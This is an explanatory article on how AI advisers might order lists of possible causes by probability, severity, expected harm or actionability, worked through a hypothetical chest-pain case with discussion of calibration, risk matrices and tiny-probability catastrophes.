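# Ordering lists of possibilities by probability, severity or actionability in AI advice

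## What it means to order a list by probability, severity or actionability

When someone asks an AI system what is causing a symptom or a fault, or what might go wrong with a plan, the answer is usually a list of possibilities. An *ordering principle* is the rule for choosing which item comes first. The obvious rule is to start with the most likely possibility. Other rules start with the most dangerous one, or the one where prompt action would prevent the most harm. These rules often produce different orders, because the most likely explanation of a problem is often harmless. Doctors faced this choice long before AI, in every *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Engineers face it too when an alarm has several possible causes.

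### One patient, five possible causes

*Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026), a paper on medical AI, describes a hypothetical patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest discomfort, an ambiguous history and an examination that finds nothing. An AI tool lists five possible causes and gives each a probability. The paper also gives each condition a risk, meaning the chance that someone who actually has it will die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days.

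| Possible cause | What it is | Probability | Risk if present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | Stomach acid rising into the gullet | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| Muscle pain | Soreness or strain in the chest wall | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | A sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, as in a heart attack | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Pulmonary embolism | A blood clot in the lung | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Aortic dissection | A tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's largest artery | 0.04 | 0.50 |

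Humpherys and Jones chose all these hypothetical numbers to show how a calculation works. They also assume that exactly one of the five causes is responsible. A practical tool would need to include more causes and allow for two at once.

The probabilities are specific to this patient, whereas the risks are the same for everyone who has the condition. Any ranking by severity depends on what treatment patients are assumed to receive, which outcomes are counted and over what period. These are risks under usual care, so a disease that kills most untreated people but that hospitals treat well would look mild in the last column. A heart attack that the patient survives with a badly weakened heart would also look mild, because the column counts only deaths and cardiac arrests in the first month.

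### Four orders for the same five causes

*Probability order* starts with the most likely possibility. Reflux comes first, with a probability of 0.52, and dissection comes last. *Severity order* starts with the possibility that would do the most harm if true, however unlikely it is. Dissection moves from last to first, because half of the people who have it die or suffer a cardiac arrest within the month.

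Each of these orders uses only one column of the table. *Expected harm* uses both, multiplying the probability of a possibility by the harm it would do if true. By this measure, coronary syndrome ranks first, with 0.18 × 0.15 = 0.027, followed by dissection with 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.020 and embolism with 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008. Among 1,000 patients with the same output from the tool, coronary syndrome would account for 27 deaths or cardiac arrests, dissection for 20 and embolism for 8, while reflux and muscle pain together would account for fewer than one. Adding up all five products gives the *propagated risk*, the overall chance of a bad outcome, which here is 0.0557.

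Expected harm doesn't account for how much of the harm can be prevented. *Actionability order* puts first the possibility for which acting now prevents the most expected harm. The table has no column for this because Humpherys and Jones leave treatment effects to a separate decision analysis. Suppose, as a further invented assumption, that prompt action prevents 20% of the expected harm from coronary syndrome, 30% from dissection, 90% from embolism, and none from the rest. Embolism then comes first, with 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.0072 of expected harm prevented, ahead of dissection (0.0060) and coronary syndrome (0.0054).

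| Ordering principle | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Reflux (0.52) | Muscle pain and coronary syndrome (0.18 each) | Embolism (0.08) | Dissection (0.04) |
| Severity | Dissection (0.50) | Coronary syndrome (0.15) | Embolism (0.10) | Reflux and muscle pain (0.001 each) |
| Expected harm | Coronary syndrome (0.027) | Dissection (0.020) | Embolism (0.008) | Reflux (0.00052), then muscle pain (0.00018) |
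| Actionability | Embolism (0.0072) | Dissection (0.0060) | Coronary syndrome (0.0054) | Reflux and muscle pain (0) |

A different condition ranks first in each of the four orders, and some of these leads are much more secure than others. Reflux is far ahead on probability, and dissection is far ahead on severity. Coronary syndrome would lose its lead in expected harm if the probability of dissection rose from 0.04 to a little over 0.054. Embolism's lead in actionability is even weaker, because it would end if prompt action averted 27% of the harm from coronary syndrome instead of 20%.

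The proportions would also be different in real patients. Casarin, Pirot and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the performance of a triage scale for chest pain patients*, established the final diagnoses of 505 people who came to a Brussels emergency department with chest pain. The largest group, 38.6%, never got a specific diagnosis. Muscle and joint pain accounted for 24.8%, coronary syndrome for 16.8%, reflux for 3.8% and embolism for 1.6%. One patient had a dissection. The study left out people who came by ambulance, so it probably understates the serious causes. The proportions also vary between settings. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2021), a pocket edition of the American Heart Association's guidance, puts coronary syndrome at only 5.1% of emergency patients with chest pain.

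If the Brussels shares are used as the probabilities for an average patient there, and the hypothetical risks and treatment effects stay the same, coronary syndrome ranks first on both expected harm (0.025, against 0.0016 for embolism and 0.0010 for dissection) and actionability. How much the ordering principles disagree therefore depends on the case, and for some patients two or three of them will put the same item first.

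### Where the three principles come from

The distinction comes from clinical medicine. Richardson, Wilson and colleagues (1999) named three approaches to a differential diagnosis in *Users' guides to the medical literature*, part of a series in the medical journal JAMA that taught doctors to apply research. A doctor using a probabilistic approach considers the more likely conditions first. A prognostic approach prioritizes the conditions that are most serious if left undiagnosed and untreated, and a pragmatic approach prioritizes those that respond best to treatment.

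These closely match probability, severity and actionability order, except that actionability order multiplies response to treatment by expected harm. Ranking by response alone would put reflux high on the list, since acid-suppressing drugs often relieve it. Multiplying by expected harm moves reflux to the bottom, because there is almost no harm to prevent.

*W. Scott Richardson, MD, discusses differential diagnosis*, an interview with the guide's first author, describes how doctors combine the approaches in practice. The most common condition usually becomes the leading hypothesis, and the doctor picks tests that could confirm it. The differential also covers "what we want to make sure it isn't". To rule out these active alternatives, the doctor needs tests that are good at excluding a disease. In Richardson's example of chest pain, doctors test for dissection, coronary syndrome and tension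 pneumothorax (a collapsed lung with air trapped under pressure) even when something else is more likely, because all three are serious and treatable.

In medicine, a *must-not-miss condition* is one that belongs on the list even when it is unlikely, because missing it causes grave and often preventable harm. Emergency doctors often work *worst-first*, considering and excluding dangerous causes before likely ones. A *two-part list* has one labelled part for what is likely and another for what the reader must exclude.

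Richardson also reports that, in studies going back to the late 1960s, doctors are fairly good at saying that one condition is more likely than another but much worse at estimating the absolute probability of either, especially for less probable conditions. Ordering by probability requires only the comparison, while ordering by expected harm requires the absolute estimates, including the small ones that doctors find hardest. In the chest-pain table, for example, which condition comes first depends on whether dissection has a probability of 0.04 or 0.06. Someone who cannot estimate small probabilities confidently therefore has a reason to consider severity separately instead of multiplying it by probability.

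Cahan and Cimino (2017), in *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, apply similar considerations to diagnostic software, but with urgency in place of actionability. They write that the most probable disease may matter little to how the patient fares, while missing a severe but less likely one can have grave consequences. They propose scoring diseases for severity, using measures such as survival and complication rates, and treat urgency as a separate reason for priority. A stroke or heart attack requires immediate action, whereas for other conditions a delay changes nothing. A slow cancer can be as deadly as a dissection without being as urgent, since it can leave time for an appointment next week. The definition of actionability order includes the word "now" to account for this difference in urgency.

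*Pragmatic trials can address diagnostic controversies*, a 2022 paper on gestational diabetes, takes the pragmatic approach much further. It applies the philosopher Charles Peirce's pragmatism to medicine and argues that a diagnosis is clinically meaningful only if it makes a practical difference to how patients fare. This is a sound guide to what a doctor should do next, but it is less convincing as a rule for what to include in a patient's list, because people also want to know about untreatable conditions, if only to plan around them.

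### Four jobs for a list

The right order for a list depends on its purpose, which may be to report beliefs, warn the reader, set the order in which to check things, or offer actions.

Probability order suits a report of beliefs, where the reader wants to know what the adviser thinks is going on and the item the adviser considers most probable should come first. Such a report is most useful when it has good *calibration*, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the things stated turn out true. Of all the patients to whom a well-calibrated tool gives a 0.52 probability of reflux, about 52 in 100 should have it. Calibration is a property of groups. Humpherys and Jones point out that a tool can be perfectly calibrated while giving every patient the average rates in the population, so calibration alone does not make a list informative about one person.

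AI developers often ask their systems for a list ordered by probability. In *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), the prompt for the diagnostic task tells the model to identify the "most probable diagnoses" and rank ten of them, and a second model then records the rank of the correct condition. The usual score for such a list is *top-k accuracy*, the share of cases in which the correct answer is among the first k items. Cahan and Cimino give an early example, an evaluation of 23 symptom checkers for patients in which top-1 accuracy was 34% and top-20 accuracy was 58%.

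A warning, on the other hand, is meant to keep the reader from overlooking something terrible, so severity order suits it, as long as there is some lower limit on probability. Without that limit, a warning about chest pain would open with whichever rare catastrophe has the highest death rate, and the reader would learn nothing about the case. The writer can use one principle to choose which conditions to include and another to order them.

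*ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI doctors in simulated consultations, uses severity to help decide which diagnoses belong on the list and probability to order them. For full marks on the differential, a model must give at least three reasonable diagnoses, including conditions that are "highly lethal but treatable", and rank them by clinical probability. A model that never considers the most dangerous explanation gets zero. Similarly, graders in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) do not penalize a model for leaving out an improbable or non-urgent alternative, provided that it includes every must-not-miss diagnosis.

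A list can also convey danger through labels as well as position. MedlinePlus, a health-information site for the public, arranges the causes of chest pain by organ, with the heart and blood vessels before the lungs. MSD Manuals' *Some Causes and Features of Chest Pain* does the same, but adds the words "immediately life threatening" beneath heart attack and dissection. That is sensible for a page with thousands of readers, since its writers cannot know any one reader's probabilities. An AI system that has just heard the patient's history can estimate them better, so it has less reason to order the causes by organ.

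Deciding what to check first takes information that the chest-pain table doesn't contain: how much harm builds up while a possibility goes unchecked, how much a check would settle, and how easy the check is to do. Casarin and colleagues report that European and American guidelines call for an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, within ten minutes of first medical contact when doctors suspect a cardiac cause. Coronary syndrome is neither the most likely nor the deadliest cause in the table, but this check comes first because the test is quick and some heart attacks need immediate treatment to reopen an artery.

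The decision to check or treat at all depends on the *action threshold*, the probability above which acting on a possibility does more good than harm. This threshold can be far below one half. Humpherys and Jones describe a hypothetical insurance rule that pays for a scan only if a serious cause is more likely than not. The three serious causes in the chest-pain table have a combined probability of 0.30, so the insurer would not pay for the scan, even though half of the patients with a dissection die or have a cardiac arrest within a month. Cahan and Cimino likewise expect the thresholds for testing and treating to vary with the severity of the disease.

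A list that offers actions contains things to do rather than possible causes, and a ranking of causes does not translate directly into a ranking of actions. The value of an action depends on everything that might be wrong, including the possibilities in which the action does damage. For example, one scan of the blood vessels in the chest can look for both embolism and dissection, while a blood-thinning drug treats an embolism but can be disastrous for someone with a dissection.

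### A system with a separate order for each job

*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) describes Vista, a system that kept these jobs separate while interpreting live data from the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. It went into service at NASA's Mission Control in Houston in 1993. Engineers there had to decide quickly whether to stop firing an engine. Continuing during a malfunction could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, while stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or miss a chance to re-enter the atmosphere.

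When the probability of a fault passed a small threshold, Vista displayed the possible faults in order of likelihood, with a graph of their probabilities. It also displayed a list of possible actions in order of *expected utility*, a measure of how good the results of an action are on average. Horvitz and Barry calculate it for an action A taken after a delay t as

EU(A, t) = Σ p(H) × u(A, H, t),

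where the sum runs over every possible state H of the engine, p(H) is the probability of that state given the sensor readings, and u is the value of the result if the state is H and the engineer takes action A after that delay. Every fault contributes to the score of every action, so the best action can be one that nobody would choose for the likeliest fault alone. The delay matters because the value of the same action falls as a fault persists. For deciding which faults an engineer should look at first, Vista used yet another quantity, the expected cost of delay in reviewing each fault.

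Recent AI systems make part of this separation. *CAREAgent* (2026) is an AI agent that drafts clinical orders such as tests and prescriptions. Its instructions are to rank diagnoses by likelihood when none is definite, and to classify the orders by importance and urgency. The agent therefore keeps its diagnoses and recommended orders in separate lists, much as Vista did.

### How a correct list can mislead

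Suppose an AI adviser gives the chest-pain patient a correct list of possible causes, ordered from most to least probable: reflux, muscle pain, coronary syndrome, embolism, dissection (a torn aorta). A patient who thinks the list is ordered by urgency will conclude that dissection is the last thing to worry about, and may wait until morning. If the adviser lists the same causes by severity instead, the patient may go home convinced of having a torn aorta, when the probability is 4%. Both mistakes happen because the patient doesn't know what the order means, so more medical knowledge on the adviser's part would not prevent them.

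Doctors create the same ambiguity when they name only one possibility. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, a 2024 experiment with written cases, some doctors mentioned a single diagnosis, typically either the most likely one or the most important one to exclude. A patient who hears only one diagnosis can't tell which of these it is. In a case of anaemia, 83% of the doctors named a possible benign cause and only 42% explicitly mentioned cancer, although myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, was an important reason for the tests. The other doctors' patients would have been told accurately what was likely, but not why they were having the tests.

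Software can make the error without any human reader. In Humpherys and Jones's example, the patient's health insurer pays for a scan when the risk of death or cardiac arrest is at least 2%. If the doctor's office submits the request with the diagnosis code for reflux, the first item on the probability list, the insurer's rule uses a risk of 0.1% and rejects it, although the patient's propagated risk is 5.57%. Reflux was correctly listed as the most likely diagnosis, but the rule applied the risk for reflux as if it were the patient's overall risk.

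People who grade AI systems can misread a list in much the same way. If a model orders its list by severity, the patient's actual condition will often be low on it, and a grader who scores the rank of the correct answer will record a failure. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) addresses part of this problem by having graders judge a differential on the information available when the model made it, and give weight to rank order when that evidence supports a clinical priority. A defensible list should not lose marks solely because the eventual diagnosis was not at the top.

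## Combining probability and severity into one score

Expected harm is the natural single score because it estimates the number of bad outcomes. A hospital that could prevent all the harm from one cause would do the most good by choosing the cause with the highest expected harm. For every 1,000 patients in the chest-pain example, choosing coronary syndrome would prevent 27 deaths or cardiac arrests. Choosing the most severe cause would prevent 20, and choosing the most probable cause would prevent fewer than one.

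Expected harms also add up, so merging or splitting items doesn't change the total, but it can change the order. If the adviser combined dissection and embolism into "a problem in the large blood vessels of the chest", the new item would score 0.020 + 0.008 = 0.028 and rank just above coronary syndrome (0.027).

### What the score assumes

To multiply and compare harms, the adviser needs to put them all on one numerical scale. The chest-pain table avoids this need by counting only deaths and cardiac arrests. Suppose a fifth of people with coronary syndrome survive with a badly weakened heart, and the patient considers this 0.3 times as bad as dying. Including this outcome would add 0.18 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.011 to the score for coronary syndrome, raising it to 0.038. The 0.3 is a value judgment, and another patient might choose 0.1 or 0.6. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* similarly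 notes that organizations can rank different kinds of loss together if they can express them in common terms, such as money.

The score also requires probabilities that are accurate enough to multiply, and not just to compare.

Finally, expected harm assumes the reader is neutral about risk. A 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a 0.5% chance of losing $100,000 both have an expected loss of $500, but many people would pay more to avoid the second because it could ruin them. Decision theorists usually adjust the harm scale so that losing $100,000 counts as more than 100 times as bad as losing $1,000. This assumption of neutrality matters little in the chest-pain table, because every row concerns the same outcome and any patient would prefer a lower chance of it.

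### From the probabilities of causes to the patient's risk

A doctor deciding whether the patient can go home needs the overall chance of a bad outcome as well as the order of the causes. Humpherys and Jones derive this propagated risk from the law of total probability. Let A be death or cardiac arrest within 30 days, and let x be everything the tool has been told about the patient. Since exactly one cause is responsible, the chance of A is the sum of the chances of A occurring with each cause:

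P(A | x) = Σ P(i | x) × P(A | i, x)

Here P(i | x) is the probability that this patient has cause i, and P(A | i, x) is the risk to this patient if cause i is present. The equation is exact, but nobody knows the true values on the right-hand side. Humpherys and Jones replace them with the tool's reported probability for each cause, qᵢ, and the risk for everyone who has that cause, rᵢ:

Propagated risk = Σ qᵢ × rᵢ

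For the chest-pain patient, this gives 5.57% again, over fifty times the 0.1% that a system would report if it kept only the label "reflux".

The propagated risk equals the patient's true risk if the tool's probabilities are correct and the patient's details add no information about the danger once the cause is known. Humpherys and Jones call the second condition *rigidity*, a term from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating beliefs on uncertain evidence.

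Their other example comes from breast imaging, where radiologists use standard categories called BI-RADS. Category 3 means "probably benign", with at most about a 2% chance of cancer. Category 4A means low suspicion, with a chance above 2% and up to 10%. In the example, 1% of the lesions in category 3 and 6% of those in category 4A are cancers. An AI tool gives one scan a 70% probability of belonging in category 3 and a 30% probability of belonging in 4A.

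Of 1,000 such scans, about 700 would belong in category 3 and include 7 cancers, while the 300 in category 4A would include 18. The propagated risk is therefore 2.5%, which is above the 2% ceiling for category 3, the most likely category. The risk can exceed that ceiling because the ceiling applies only to scans that really belong in category 3, and this scan has a 70% chance of being one of them. With these cancer rates, the risk stays above 2% until the tool's probability for category 3 reaches 80%.

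Humpherys and Jones don't conclude that anyone should move the scan to category 4A, since BI-RADS categories are for assessing images, not for sorting risk estimates. The margin is also thin, because if the cancer rate in each category could differ from the assumed rate by half a percentage point, the patient's risk could be anywhere from 2% to 3%.

### What is lost when only the top label remains

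Humpherys and Jones separate two errors that occur when a system passes on only its most likely label, one of which is a loss of information. Suppose a tool gives two patients the same leading diagnosis with 70% confidence, and that diagnosis carries a 1% risk. If the remaining 30% belongs to a condition with a 2% risk for one patient and a 90% risk for the other, their propagated risks are 1.3% and 27.7%. This difference is lost if the system passes on only the label, even if it includes the confidence.

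The other error is to use the wrong risk for the label. Some of the people whom a tool labels with reflux have a dissection that it missed, so the death rate in the labeled group can be higher than among people who truly have reflux. A hospital could correct this error without the tool's other probabilities by following up everyone with that label and measuring how many die, but it still couldn't tell which of those patients were in the most danger. Humpherys and Jones argue that a fair test of propagation should compare it with this measured rate, because comparing it only with the risk of true reflux would overstate its benefit.

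Keeping only the label is sometimes harmless. Suppose a clinic acts whenever the risk is at least some threshold. If the leading label has probability q and risk r, then dropping the other possibilities can change the calculated risk by at most

B = (1 − q) × the largest difference between r and the risk of any other possibility.

If the label's risk r is further than B from the threshold, the label and the full set of probabilities must lead to the same decision. In the breast-imaging example, B is 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, but the label's risk of 0.01 is only 0.01 below the 2% threshold, so the condition fails, and the two decisions differ. At 90% confidence in category 3, B falls to 0.005 and the decisions agree. For chest pain with the same 2% threshold, the condition would require the tool to assign reflux a probability above 96%.

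The condition guarantees that decisions agree, but they can also agree when it fails. A tool that gave reflux 90% and muscle pain 10% would not meet the condition, even though the risk is 0.1% with or without the label. This is because B depends on the deadliest diagnosis in the table, even if its probability is zero.

A list that stops after a few items loses information in a similar way. If the adviser names only reflux, muscle pain and coronary syndrome, those three contribute 2.77 percentage points to the risk and leave 12% of the probability unlisted. If the adviser reports that 12%, and the unlisted conditions have risks between 10% and 50%, the reader can work out that the full risk is between 4.0% and 8.8%. If the adviser rescales the three probabilities to add up to one, the calculated risk is 3.1%, which is below that range.

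### When propagation does worse than the label

Propagation can mislead even when the probabilities are correct, because a table of average risks may not fit the patient. Humpherys and Jones prove this with a formula. In an invented example, the chest-pain patient is young and stable, and each serious cause is only a tenth as dangerous for such patients as it is on average. The true risk is then 0.62%. The label gives 0.1%, about half a percentage point too low, while propagation gives 5.57%, about five points too high. With a threshold of 2%, the label happens to lead to the right decision and propagation to the wrong one.

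This error would not change the order of the three serious causes, because all their risks fell by the same factor. The order would change if, for example, the patient's youth made coronary syndrome much less dangerous but left dissection as deadly as before.

The probabilities can also become wrong when a tool moves to a new setting. Suppose developers built the breast-imaging tool where category 3 scans outnumbered 4A scans by 90 to 10, and a clinic then uses it where the ratio is 60 to 40. Category 3 was nine times as common as 4A and is now 1.5 times as common, so the odds in its favor should fall by a factor of six. For a scan that looks the same, the correct probability of category 3 falls from 70% to 28%, and that of 4A rises from 30% to 72%. The propagated risk rises from 2.5% to 4.6%, and 4A becomes the more likely category.

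### How easily the order changes

If the other scores in the chest-pain table stay the same, dissection ranks first in expected harm at a probability of 5.4% and falls below embolism at probabilities under 0.008 / 0.50 = 1.6%. Dissection could therefore rank first, second or third at probabilities that many people would call "a few percent".

An error in the severity estimate has the same effect. With its probability fixed at 4%, dissection would move to first place if its 30-day risk were above 67.5% instead of 50%, and to third if it were below 20%.

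Shared errors matter less for the order because they cancel out. If the tool overstated the probability of every serious cause by a factor of two, those causes would stay in the same order, but the propagated risk would nearly double. A system can therefore rank dangers adequately even if it can't reliably estimate how much danger the patient is in. It still has to get the ratios right, because coronary syndrome ranks above dissection only while it is more than 3.3 times as probable. An adviser who can't tell 4% from 6% should treat the two as tied.

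### How accurate are the probabilities that AI systems state?

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested agents built on eight recent models with 287 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were unknown on July 1, 2026. To measure *expected calibration error*, they sorted the forecasts into ten equal bins (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), compared the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. GPT-6 Astra had an error of 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 was almost as accurate overall, but its calibration error was 0.110. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its probabilities are reliable enough to multiply by severity.

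Even 5.8 points is much more than the 1.4 points by which dissection's assumed probability would have to rise to put it first. A lower average error wouldn't show that the order is right, because 1.6%, 4% and 5.4% all fall in the same bin. If dissection were present in 2% of one half of the patients and 6% of the other half, a model that assigned 4% to every patient would have no calibration error, but it would order the list the same way for both halves.

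Stated probabilities may also be too coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports a 2024 finding by Xiong and colleagues that models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly a multiple of five. If an adviser rounds to multiples of five, every probability between 2.5% and 7.5% becomes 5%, and a 2% chance of dissection becomes zero. The models tested are old now, but any adviser that rounds this way loses the same information. Xiong and colleagues also found that asking for several guesses, with a probability for each, reduced calibration error, which favors asking for a list.

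Medical evidence is more direct but mixed. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a diagnostic system for hospitals and clinics with few resources that had a calibration error of 0.275. Calibration was weakest for critical conditions, where expected harm depends most on calibration. The developers therefore made the order and a severity label the main signals on the screen, and showed relative likelihood as a bar instead of a prominent percentage.

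*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) compared models that attach a probability to each answer with ordinary language models, using exam questions and case descriptions. One of the specialized models, Jev, gave probabilities close to the observed frequencies on the exam questions. But calibration differed between the two tasks, even within one specialty, although there were only 52 cases. Smaller, locally run language models stated probabilities that barely distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. The specialized models' calibration gave them no practical advantage over the frontier model GPT-6 Sol. The paper also points out that probabilities spread over a fixed set of answers don't allow for the correct answer being absent, which is a problem for any table that assumes one of five causes must be responsible.

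A language model can overestimate the risk of serious complications, which would push them upward in a list ranked by expected harm. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared how a language model and intensive-care specialists estimated the risk of a dangerous loss of blood flow to the brain after a hemorrhage. The model tended to estimate too high. It gave false reassurance about fewer patients than the specialists did, but it also rated as high-risk more patients who never developed the complication. The researchers attribute this to a more cautious threshold, not to a better ability to distinguish patients who would develop it from those who wouldn't.

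Severity estimates can go wrong too. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast quantities such as measles cases in US states before the vaccine. Each forecast was a range of values, including one that the model gave only a 10% chance of being exceeded. In long-range forecasts, more capable models did worse on series whose growth accelerates and then reverses, because they set the top of the range too high. They did better on series with steady growth, even when those also crashed. The problem did not show up in scores based only on whether a value passed a single threshold. Newer models have overtaken the ones in this study, but its results are still a good reason to test severity estimates separately from probability estimates.

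People have similar trouble with small probabilities. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 20,000 horse races in which bettors overestimated low chances of winning. According to the paper, good forecasting overall doesn't guarantee calibration at extreme probabilities.

Developers can improve a model's probabilities by comparing them with outcomes. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) reports that training a model on what happened cut its calibration error from 0.174 to 0.053. Correcting the probabilities afterwards can also work. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* found that raw probabilities for sepsis, gastric cancer and leukemia bunched near 0 and 1, but after correction were about as good as those from the best conventional methods. The choice of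 correction mattered, since one common method squeezed all the probabilities into a narrow band and made decisions worse for two of the three diseases. Both approaches need a record of outcomes, which takes a long time to collect for a rare condition.

A language model can score a diagnosis by how predictable its name is as a continuation of the case description, but this score is no substitute for a probability because it also depends on how common and how long the name is. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues tested this method in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, using a small language model on 392 published cases with lists that 2023 chatbots had written. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect diagnosis, the correct one was more predictable about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method did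 not reliably rank the correct diagnosis above its strongest rival.

### Grades instead of quantities

When probability and severity are hard to quantify, organizations often use a *risk matrix*, a grid with grades of likelihood along one side and grades of severity along the other. Each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance suggests between three and eight grades per side. Some methods number the grades and multiply the likelihood number by the severity number.

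The chest-pain table shows what can go wrong. Suppose a probability under 10% is grade 1, 10% to 30% is grade 2, and anything higher is grade 3. Suppose risk if present is graded the same way, with boundaries at 1% and 20%.

| Possible cause | Probability grade | Severity grade | Product of grades | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary syndrome | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.027 |
| Dissection | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.020 |
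| Reflux | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.00052 |
| Embolism | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.008 |
| Muscle pain | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.00018 |

Reflux ties with dissection and ranks above embolism, although dissection has 38 times the expected harm of reflux and embolism has 15 times. The grades record only an order. Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that multiplying such numbers has no more meaning than multiplying the words "high" and "moderate". Grade 3 is not three times grade 1, and in this table dissection is 500 times as severe as reflux.

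Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a risk matrix can give the higher priority to the smaller risk. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military standard. One fault leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably qualify for the highest frequency grade. The first fault gets a medium priority because each leak is negligible, while the second gets a high one. But the first fault leaks 52.5 pounds a week in total, more than five times as much as the second.

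Cox also found that matrices can do worse than chance when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) describe the argument in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, using a two-by-two matrix. In the example, frequency and severity each range from 0 to 1, count as high above 0.5, and always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a frequency of 0.65 gets a medium priority because its frequency is high, but its risk is only 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales gets a low priority, though its risk is 0.14. Every medium-priority hazard in this example has a smaller risk than every low-priority one, so choosing between them at random would work better than using the matrix.

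Vatanpour and colleagues then tested for this problem using 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had the strong negative correlation that Cox's argument requires (−0.81). The matrix still sorted the real infections correctly, and the researchers produced a reversal only by adding hypothetical infections that fitted the same pattern. The real data did show the matrix's lack of precision, since the "low" cells contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They conclude that a matrix can inform decisions but should not determine them. A matrix seems adequate for separating obviously serious possibilities from obviously trivial ones, but it offers little help with coronary syndrome and dissection.

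*Failure mode and effects analysis*, a method in which engineers list the ways a product can fail, adds a third rating for how hard each failure is to detect. The *risk priority number* is usually the product of severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, each rated from 1 to 10. Suppose a brake failure scores 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and a rattling dashboard scores 3 × 6 × 4 = 72, so the rattle ranks first. Krisper objects that the severity scale mixes annoyances with threats to safety, and that making a fault easier to detect can lower the number dramatically without making the hazard any less severe. Engineers can fix a fault that they find before the product is sold, so they should consider detection when choosing what to do, but it doesn't justify ranking an easily detected brake fault below a rattle.

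Language models add another error when the grades are words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models assign higher probabilities than people do to both positive and negative expressions of probability. A model that converts a doctor's "unlikely" into a grade may therefore set the grade too high.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Expected harm has a problem even when the numbers are accurate. Because the score is a product, a large enough harm can make up for any probability above zero, however small. Suppose the adviser counts deaths among the whole public and considers a one-in-ten-million chance that the chest-pain patient has a new infection that will kill a million people if doctors miss it. The expected harm is 0.1 deaths, nearly four times the score for coronary syndrome, so the infection tops the list. A possibility a thousand times less likely but a million times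 worse would then displace it. Remote catastrophes would come first on every list, whatever the question, and philosophers call a rule with this consequence *fanatical*.

The order would also depend on very small probabilities, which are the numbers people know least about. To check whether events with a stated probability of one in ten million happen that often, someone would need to observe many tens of millions of cases. Still, small probabilities of great harm can deserve attention. Engineers design nuclear plants to withstand accidents that will probably never happen, and most people think that work is worthwhile.

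One reply is to set a probability floor and leave out everything below it. This is easy to apply, but the choice of floor is arbitrary and can exclude real dangers. In the Brussels emergency department that Casarin and colleagues studied, one patient in 505 had a dissection, so a floor of 1% would have kept it off an average patient's list. The result also depends on how the adviser divides the possibilities. A hundred rare diseases, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, would all fall below a floor of 1 in 10,000, although their combined probability is 0.5%. An adviser that uses a floor should therefore apply it to groups of similar dangers before applying it to single items.

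Another option is to put an upper limit on harm. The chest-pain table already has one, because nothing in it can be worse than certain death or cardiac arrest for one patient. A cause's expected harm therefore can't exceed its probability, so a cause with a probability below 2.7% can't outrank coronary syndrome, however deadly it is. A limit largely solves the problem for a list about one person's health. It is harder to defend for public dangers, because with a limit of a million deaths, a disaster that killed ten million people would count as no worse than one that killed a million.

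The adviser can also report probability and severity separately. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) does this for quantities that become dangerous above a fixed level. The probability of crossing that level helps to decide whether a warning is necessary, and a second forecast describes how severe the event could be if it is crossed. Each can be checked against outcomes independently. An adviser could rank ordinary possibilities by expected harm and put remote catastrophes in a separate list, with a rough probability for each. The second list would still need a minimum probability to keep it short, but a mistake in one tiny probability would no longer change the order of everything else.

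## Ordering by what can be done about each possibility

A danger that nobody can affect gives no reason to act, however likely or severe it is. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013), first presented in 1997, describes an experimental program that helps paramedics decide which injured people to move first. In one case, a motorcyclist is unconscious after an accident. The most likely diagnosis is a severe, permanent brain injury, but the outcome of such injuries usually doesn't depend on how soon the patient reaches a hospital. The program also assigns a 10% probability to bleeding inside the skull, for which speed matters a great deal. The less likely injury is therefore the reason to leave for a trauma center immediately. The brain injury still belongs in an honest account of what is probably wrong, but it shouldn't come first in a list of reasons to hurry.

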